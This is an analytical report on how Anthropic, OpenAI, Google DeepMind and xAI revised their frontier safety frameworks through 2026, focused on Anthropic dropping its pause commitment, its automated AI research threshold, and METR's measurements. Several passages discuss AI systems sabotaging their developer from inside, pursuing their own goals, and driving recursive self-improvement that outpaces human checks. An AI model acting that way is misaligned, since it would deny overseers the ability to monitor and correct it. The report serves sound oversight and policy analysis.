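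Anthropic reasoned that the bioweapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For AI research, it was more worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside than about theft. These points are sensible, but an employee who stole and published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not undo that leak the way it can fix a jailbreak.

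This revision also loosened the policy, for reasons that did not depend on anything Anthropic had discovered that spring. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about whether the standard required protection against technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He thought such protection would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic settled the question just when, under the stricter reading, it would have had to delay the model or break its policy. This timing does not prove that the old standard was right.

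### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also blamed unclear tests, an unhelpful political climate and the cost of the higher safety levels.

Unclear tests left Anthropic in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

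Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. But its case was weak because the company itself was uncertain, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

ASL-3 had proved affordable, but Anthropic thought that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet. It cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

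Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use but had changed the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not match it. It now begins with a lower standard and promises to raise it only if competitors raise theirs or Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic previously required security against theft by states for more capable models, and now recommends it to the industry instead.

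In Version 3.0, Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with its references to cyber operations, and did not explain why. It added the risk that AI systems would sabotage the development of their successors. Its new Risk Reports cover some models used only internally, which Williams and Freund consider a real improvement because a model can be dangerous before its release. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to disclose more, but it weakened the company's duty to pause more than any earlier revision had.

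Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Apart from changes to the automated AI research threshold, the main ones were:

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April | States that Anthropic may pause in cases Appendix A does not cover | To make its position clear | Clarified |
| 3.2, April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the changelog | Tightened |
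| 3.3, May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely | Mixed |
| 3.4, July | Requires unredacted Risk Reports to reach at least 200 employees, and no longer all regular staff | To protect sensitive information as the company grows | Loosened |
| 3.4, July | Requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report | Its previous report already did so | Tightened |

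The weapons threshold became harder to meet in one way and easier in another. In version 3.0, Anthropic described a model that could significantly help a team backed by experts make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the new definition, the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. None of the four revisions restored a duty to pause.

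### Whether the promise was ever binding

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, did not regard it as a betrayal. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always reserved the right to loosen it if other developers did not make similar commitments. He had thought of the 2023 policy as a first attempt that would change a great deal. He thought people should judge each revision on its merits rather than treat loosening a policy as dishonourable in itself. He conceded that the policy had given the impression that Anthropic would pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

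Karnofsky also thought the promise had distorted the company's judgement of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its policy would require a very costly pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

Employees can be reluctant to report a danger when the report would force their employer to pause. Dropping the pause should make the reports more candid, but it also means that a candid report no longer triggers a pause. Anthropic could instead have given the decision to pause to outsiders with no stake in the result. This would have relieved the pressure on its staff and kept the promise, but it would also have let someone else halt its training.

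In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz collected evidence that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as much firmer than Karnofsky described. Oliver Habryka said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Some had also told him that they were aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not achieve it. Habryka said that Karnofsky, however, had always described a weaker commitment.

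These were private conversations, but some written evidence supports his account. In 2023 a forum commenter complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". After version 3.0 he said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change. That is a fair reading of his words, but the commenter had been asking what Anthropic would do, which turned out to depend on whether its leaders still thought a pause was a good idea.

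Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, was more apologetic. He wrote that the text of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 reflected. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He thought the new policy was better, but felt something like grief for the old one.

Thomas also revealed that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025. Anthropic still opened version 2.1 that March, and version 2.2 that May, by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The change had been discussed but not decided, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved version 3.0 only shortly before its publication. But anyone who took a job at Anthropic in 2025 because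 of the pause commitment would have wanted to know that colleagues were already discussing its removal.

Ruben Bloom recalled that Anthropic employees in 2022 justified their work by saying that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later did push it forward, and the scaling policy became the new reason for outsiders to worry less. Bloom's account is one person's memory, but it describes an earlier promise that helped people continue working and was replaced by another when it failed.

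Hardly anyone in the dispute wanted Anthropic to keep its promise to pause just because it had made one. Habryka thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change openly and in advance, but concluded that its policy now contained "no commitments, only statements of intent".

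Williams and Freund reacted badly at first and then warmed to the new policy. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind when the time came to pause, keep it and use the exception for careless rivals, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They worried mainly that Anthropic would still largely grade its own work and that other companies would copy the looser policy but not the new reports.

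This history suggests that the promise to pause bound Anthropic only weakly. The promise did make retreat harder, because Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for the change and Anthropic lost some people's trust when it came. But Anthropic could cancel its own promise, and evidently found that easier than keeping it.

Anthropic may still slow down without the promise. Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's six-week training delay in late 2026 is probably too short to qualify, but Anthropic chose it when no written threshold required it. That gives some support to Karnofsky's belief that a flexible policy leaves room for caution.

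### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' written policies and shows what OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised by 2025. The comparison was done for SaferAI, a group that studies risk management. Simeon Campos, a co-author, had called for nuclear-style standards in 2023.

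OpenAI did not say whether its promised halt at the Critical level would include withdrawing models already in use. It counted a harm as severe if thousands of people died or suffered grave injuries, or if the damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say how probable such harm could be before it became unacceptable. Its threshold for AI that improves itself was one of the few numerical thresholds in the industry. It would be met if progress equivalent to a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasted for several months.

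OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leaders may act without it. The board can reverse their decisions, which makes OpenAI one of only two companies in the comparison with strong board oversight of risk.

Google DeepMind loosened its framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. The company had said it "will" update its safety arguments through further testing, but changed this to "may", if necessary. It replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research no longer included the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace, and referred only to "historical rates". However, it was the only company whose framework covered all four main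 types of risk the researchers looked for, including harmful manipulation of people.

Both companies also have clauses that let a competitor's behaviour affect their own standards. Anthropic and Meta have had similar ones:

| Framework | What a competitor's behaviour can change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (2024 to 2025) | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes or approaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
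| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic promises its strongest precautions only if competitors take them or it has a clear lead |
| OpenAI (2025) | OpenAI may judge its safeguards partly by comparison with competitors' practices |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 (2025) | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (2025) | Google DeepMind may cite the added risk relative to competitors' models to justify deployment |
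| Meta (2025) | A threshold applies only if Meta's model would "uniquely enable" the threat |

A single clause of this kind can be reasonable, but the clauses can interact. In a hypothetical case where three companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself to add up to 1 percentage point to the existing risk with each release, six releases could raise the risk by 6 points without any company breaking its limit. Anthropic's 2023 footnote was meant to prevent this.

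The companies that loosened their frameworks without giving reasons are harder to judge than Anthropic. The most awkward case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. xAI may have had good reasons for removing them, but it did not publish any.

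### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers each scored different groups of criteria, and two more reviewed all the scores.

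One criterion asked whether a company had a clear policy of putting development on hold if its safeguards fell short:

| Company | Overall score | Score for putting development on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% or less |
| Meta | 21% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% or less |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% or less |
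| xAI | 16% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 25% or less |
| Magic | 11% | 25% or less |
| Naver | 10% | 25% or less |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% or less |

The median overall score was only 18 percent, but the researchers chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal without developing new practices.

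The scores for putting development on hold are less precise than they look. Anthropic earned 50 percent for promising to pause the training of more capable models, with weaker language about withdrawing them from use. xAI earned the same score for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to decide whether the risks meet that standard and whether to shut the system down if they do.

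The researchers also judged only what companies had written. They acknowledged that this could rate a company too highly if it ignores its own policy, and mentioned that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other groups, which also look at companies' research and reports on individual models, have ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta.

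A more basic limitation is that the scores don't measure how long a promise will last. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy scored highest of the twelve frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed, but within months Anthropic had removed the pause commitment behind its 50 percent score. The researchers credited Anthropic with explaining the change publicly and at length, and contrasted this with the unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI.

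### Learning or postponing

Several of Anthropic's revisions count as learning, because the company would probably have written them into the policy in 2023 if it had known then what it found out later. Only experience could show that testing every three months would crowd out better tests, or that a sixfold margin was more precise than the science allowed. A large laboratory trial also failed to settle how much models help with biological weapons, which was new information even though Anthropic had warned in 2023 that such evaluations were "fundamentally difficult".

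The argument about competitors is much weaker. Anthropic knew in 2023 that its competitors might be careless, and it wrote a footnote rejecting their carelessness as an excuse. It also knew that the higher safety levels might require breakthroughs, which is why it promised to pause if it could not meet them. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said that the company had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026. A company can learn from a wrong forecast, but a promise to pause unilaterally could only matter if other companies did not pause too.

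The direction of the changes is suggestive but not conclusive. Six revisions made a compulsory pause less likely: the demoted replication threshold, the missing safety margin, the wider exception for competitors, the abandoned promise about future tests, the narrower security standard and version 3.0. Two made it more likely by adding thresholds for AI research and for state weapons programmes. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least six of the eight would make a pause less likely about 14 percent of the time. But version 3.0 also removed the duty to pause from both added thresholds, so neither tightening lasted.

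In May 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the first bioweapons threshold, so it adopted the ASL-3 safeguards in case they had. In February 2026 it cited the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to stop promising a pause at higher levels. The main difference was that Anthropic could adopt the ASL-3 safeguards and keep working, while it expected the higher ones to halt or severely limit its work.

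The revisions show both learning and postponement. Anthropic learned a good deal about how to test models and which safeguards it could build, but what it learned about the pause itself was mostly how much it would have to give up to keep the promise.

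## How Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was defined and reached

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. This is the closest test so far of a deferred stopping point. Recursive self-improvement is the danger Hubinger fears most, and Anthropic had named automated research as a concern two years earlier. But by November the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so meeting the threshold mainly tested what it would choose to do without that promise.

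### Two routes to the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is met if Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those people cost. If they cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would meet the threshold. A company would be unlikely to replace its staff at that price, but a warning is more useful if it comes before replacing them makes commercial sense.

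On the acceleration route, AI speeds up progress without replacing everyone. Anthropic has to judge that:

- it observes, or expects, AI capabilities improving at double the baseline rate
- automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity
- even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues

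The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

The words "plausibly" and "expects" make this threshold easier to meet. Because of "plausibly", Anthropic doesn't have to prove that AI caused the doubling, and because of "expects", it can act on a forecast. The baseline, which Anthropic raised in July 2026, is the demanding part of the definition.

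The policy also covers automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, because its models are probably strongest there and their ability is easier to measure. It adds that faster AI research could lead to all the other dangers very quickly.

### Why a doubled year is 81×

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. In a normal year, a developer might use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit through better algorithms, for a ninefold increase in effective scale. Two such years would multiply effective scale by 9 × 9, or 81, so a developer working at double the normal rate would achieve an 81× increase in one year. An 18× increase in one year, though twice the normal 9×, would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

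At *s* times the normal pace, one year brings an increase of 9 to the power *s*:

| Pace compared with normal | Increase in effective scale in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9× |
| 1.3 | 17× |
| 1.5 | 27× |
| 1.97 | 76× |
| 2 | 81× |
| 3 | 729× |

The 9× is an illustration, and Anthropic's real growth rate may be different.

In the same example, if computing power keeps growing threefold a year and AI improves only the algorithms, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of progress overall. To reach 81× in one year, the algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which ordinarily takes three years.

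The output of individual researchers might have to rise even more, since doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its results. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it (Quartz, 2026). Five months later the company still did not think its progress had doubled. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the true figure may have been much lower than four. But even a correct estimate would not have shown that the threshold was met.

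### How the definition changed

In October 2024, Anthropic introduced the threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It worried that progress might become too fast and unpredictable for its tests, and it saw automated AI research as an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper level covered models that could dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling. If a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them, but it did not have to shut the model down.

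On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower, entry-level threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the entry-level threshold, though a separate threshold for models in a position to sabotage their developer served part of the same purpose.

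Version 3.0 described the remaining threshold as AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic chose the pace of progress. It called this a clarification, and may always have meant it that way. But on the productivity reading, Anthropic would already have met the threshold if the median employee in the March survey, who reported producing four times as much, was really producing at least twice as much.

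The July change was more substantial. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the pace had to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. Version 3.4 added the comparison with the fastest sustained pace of the past. Anthropic also began requiring that continuing the trend seem "likely" to bring more acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could" do so.

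Anthropic made these changes because of an awkward case. Suppose the ordinary sources of progress dry up, perhaps because good ideas are harder to find, while AI makes up the difference. Progress stays at its old pace but would be half as fast without AI. The table shows this case and two others, with progress in invented points per year. It assumes that AI plausibly explains the gain, and looks only at the comparison of rates:

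| Case | Progress now | Expected now without AI | Fastest sustained pace before AI helped | April wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress that depends on AI | 10 | 5 | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Pace doubles because of AI | 20 | 10 | 10 | Met | Met |
| Pace rises after an earlier burst without AI | 22 | 10 | 13 | Met | Not met |

If progress is steady because AI is offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, Anthropic argues that there may be good reason to expect it to continue at the same pace. The threshold is meant "to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", so a steady pace should not count as reaching it.

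This explanation of the threshold's purpose is reasonable, but the excluded case is not safe. A company that would progress half as fast without its models already relies on them heavily, and gives them many opportunities to sabotage its work or do research that no person understands. The pace could also quickly rise by half, without any improvement in AI researchers, if a new generation of chips revived the ordinary sources of progress in the table's first case.

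The April and July changes both made the threshold harder to meet as Anthropic was getting close to it. Anthropic then declared the threshold met under the stricter wording within about four months. That makes the changes look less like postponement than their timing suggests, because a company changing the threshold to avoid meeting it would not have declared it met so soon.

### What Anthropic concluded in August

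Anthropic's early evidence on automated research was weak. METR (2026) reviewed this part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But METR thought that Anthropic had not shown this, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate AI research well before fully automating it, which had become the main issue by the autumn.

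Anthropic's next report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) calls Model 2 the more capable of the two. Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests, doing so well that the tests could no longer show what the models couldn't do.

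Outside testers had faced the same problem. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including research tasks, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On a more open-ended research task, the model had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's assessment is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not met the threshold by the replacement route. But the lack of an upper limit is a problem for Hubinger's 2023 plan, which depended on developers being able to show what a model could not do.

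The remaining route to the threshold was acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as putting the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, although it thought AI had since become a key reason why the faster pace continued. The cause matters under the July wording because, if progress without AI had already been unusually fast for three generations of models, that pace becomes part of the baseline that AI has to double. The third case in the table above is an example.

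### What METR measured

On 5 November METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research, together with its own measurement. Anthropic had given METR the private version of the report, its analyses of the speed-up, its forecasts for a future model, and data on pretraining and reinforcement learning (the main stages of training), computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It had also let METR interview staff.

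METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the analysis relies mainly on an index of overall capability. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

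The threshold of 2 lies in the middle of that interval, so METR's estimate, one of the best-informed outside measurements yet made of an AI company, could hardly show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. METR's comparison period also differs from the baseline in the policy, so even an exact figure would not have established whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

Much of the acceleration was hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz writes that adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that Mythos no longer looks like a single jump in otherwise normal progress. Someone looking only at released models could argue that it was.

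The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is worrying for anyone who plans to leave the field when self-improvement begins, because people whose job is to watch for it were late to see how far it had gone.

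Most readers cannot check the work behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR described as most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could reveal that redactions existed and share its main conclusions about risk. It saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

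### Whether Anthropic had already crossed in July

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is an early warning. It measures how fast capabilities are improving, and a company can be improving its models dangerously fast while its current models are still fairly safe. Deferring a stop depends on such warnings, but METR's reassurance covers only the July models, not their successors.

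METR calculated that figures in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but readers of the public report could not tell whether the real figure was 1.2 or 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

The evidence that Anthropic crossed the threshold earlier is not overwhelming. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, but did not say when.

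Still, since April the policy had allowed Anthropic to rely on expectations. With the figure at 1.97 in July and AI a growing part of its research, Anthropic would have needed some reason to expect the figure to stay below 2. That reason might have been the higher baseline, or doubts about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, it took 118 days to say so. In the policy's example, a developer's effective scale would have grown about twofold in that time at the normal pace, and about fourfold at the doubled pace. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase, so the delay would have taken up about half the interval between tests at the normal pace and all of it at the doubled pace.

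### Three filings in 15 days

Anthropic announced the crossing in a revision to its prospectus, the document that describes a company to people who might buy its shares. Zinner traced how the wording changed, and compared it with the system card, or safety report, for the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
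| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an earlier acceleration in time |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

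In the second amendment Anthropic also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card and the final filing don't contradict each other, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the company's pace. Anthropic thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff, but the threshold can also be met by the acceleration route, which doesn't require any single model to reach a set level of capability.

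Anthropic deserves some credit for relying on expectations. It wrote that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that acts only on those scores will always act late. On 2 November, Anthropic said this had already happened to it once. That is an unusually direct admission, and it supports the critics who doubted that developers would notice the danger in time.

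Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when, and the forecasts that METR saw are redacted. Two days after the determination, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A safety researcher who had promised to reconsider their job when the threshold was reached would have had to learn of it from amendments to a prospectus.

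Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This forecast assumes that a short, steep trend will continue, and under the July wording Anthropic has to judge that same assumption.

### What the crossing required

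Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Williams and Freund describe the company's commitment at this point as pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Some of that work was already under way or finished. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its "moonshot" security projects, which aim to protect against the world's best-resourced attackers. On 6 October, it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The system had to match the outsiders who earn rewards for finding them, but the goal covered only the filters for chemical and biological weapons.

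These measures are useful, but Anthropic may keep training and deploying models before the measures are complete. In spring 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had to put ASL-3 safeguards in place before it could deploy or store a model that had passed a threshold for them.

The November determination also exposes a gap in the policy. Several obligations apply to "highly capable" models past this threshold, but Anthropic based its determination on models it did not yet have, and had just concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not qualify. It could therefore have met the threshold without having a highly capable model, in which case the policy would not yet require an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report.

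One of the promises about competitors in Appendix A goes further because it also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic will develop "imminently". The determination may well trigger that promise, but Anthropic would have to delay only if it had a clear lead, which it would struggle to show because its rivals are so close behind.

In the 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the July version was still in force.

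### What Anthropic halted, and for how long

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had held back the pretraining of its next model. He said the company had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is close to the logic of the old if-then commitment, but Anthropic set the standard itself after the fact and can decide for itself when it has met it.

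Headlines called this a pause in releases, a pause in training or simply a pause. The measures cover different activities:

| Activity | Position after 30 November |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January, with a possible extension |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused |
| Use of a new model to improve future models' capabilities | Allowed after a 14-day wait, as an experiment |
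| Use of a new model for safety and security work | Allowed during the wait |

The six-week minimum applies to the training delay. Eadicicco reports that the release halt is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. That goal has no fixed date, and Anthropic will judge when it has been met. The halt covers the "general" release of new models, so it doesn't affect existing products. Anthropic could also still give a new model to selected customers, since it withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April without treating that as a halt to all use.

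The training delay and the release halt overlap. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presents the later release as a consequence of the later training. A model whose pretraining starts in January could not have been released in December anyway, so the release halt adds nothing at first for that model. The halt matters more for any models that Anthropic has already trained but not released.

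The delay applies to one run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. It does not cover reinforcement learning on models that are already pretrained, so training did not stop altogether. Internal use also continued, since the 14-day wait would make little sense otherwise.

The measures therefore fit the threshold poorly. The danger comes from using models inside the company to develop their successors, and METR's measurements suggest that unreleased models are part of the acceleration. Keeping a model from the public does not slow that work and could even free some computing power for it. The 14-day wait is the only halt aimed directly at this danger, and it is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

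Moving staff may do more. Nolan writes that Anthropic had shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. They came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and will stay in their new roles indefinitely. Anthropic was now moving at least 100 others, including several senior leaders. One reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that people who focused on the six weeks were overlooking these other sacrifices.

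It is less clear that the delay cost shareholders anything. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that the delay would prevent something worse, or that six weeks hardly mattered. Either way, the episode doesn't show what Anthropic would do if stopping were expensive. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose rivals are a few months behind, and it is a substantial part of a lead that size.

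It isn't clear that crossing the threshold caused the delay. The timing fits, since Anthropic announced the delay 20 days after declaring the threshold met on 10 November. But some of the staff had moved before the declaration, and Amodei called the delay proactive. Rumours had also spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated or mistaken.

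The delay shows that Anthropic can hold back some training without waiting for its rivals. In June, according to Quartz, it declined to call for an immediate pause by one company, arguing that this would change who leads the field without giving the world the broader deliberation it needs. In November it went ahead with a small delay of its own anyway. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with the model's safety and security by January. That decision will be harder than the first, because its competitors will have had six weeks to catch up.

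## What companies did when other thresholds were reached

By the time Anthropic met its threshold for automated AI research, its policy no longer required it to halt anything. Developers had attached firmer consequences to thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities. Between May 2025 and September 2026, several models reached those thresholds or came so close that tests could not show they were below them. Each time, the developer strengthened its safeguards and released the model.

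### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company could not show that the model was far enough below it. When it released Claude Opus 4 that May, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3 protection. A forum post from the same day, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, cites a TIME article reporting that safety evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build bioweapons.

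Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required stronger barriers to misuse and security against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these protections, but the company expected that a model soon would and started preparing early, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The safeguards were therefore ready when Opus 4 was, and Anthropic announced no delay. It released a companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

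This is how an if-then commitment should work. Anthropic acted before it had proof of danger, and preparing early made it easy to be cautious. But because the safeguards were ready, the case can't show whether Anthropic would have held the model back without them. The safeguards were ready partly because Anthropic had narrowed its security standard eight days before the release.

### OpenAI's High ratings

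OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do so during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A High rating can therefore delay a release but does not by itself restrict training.

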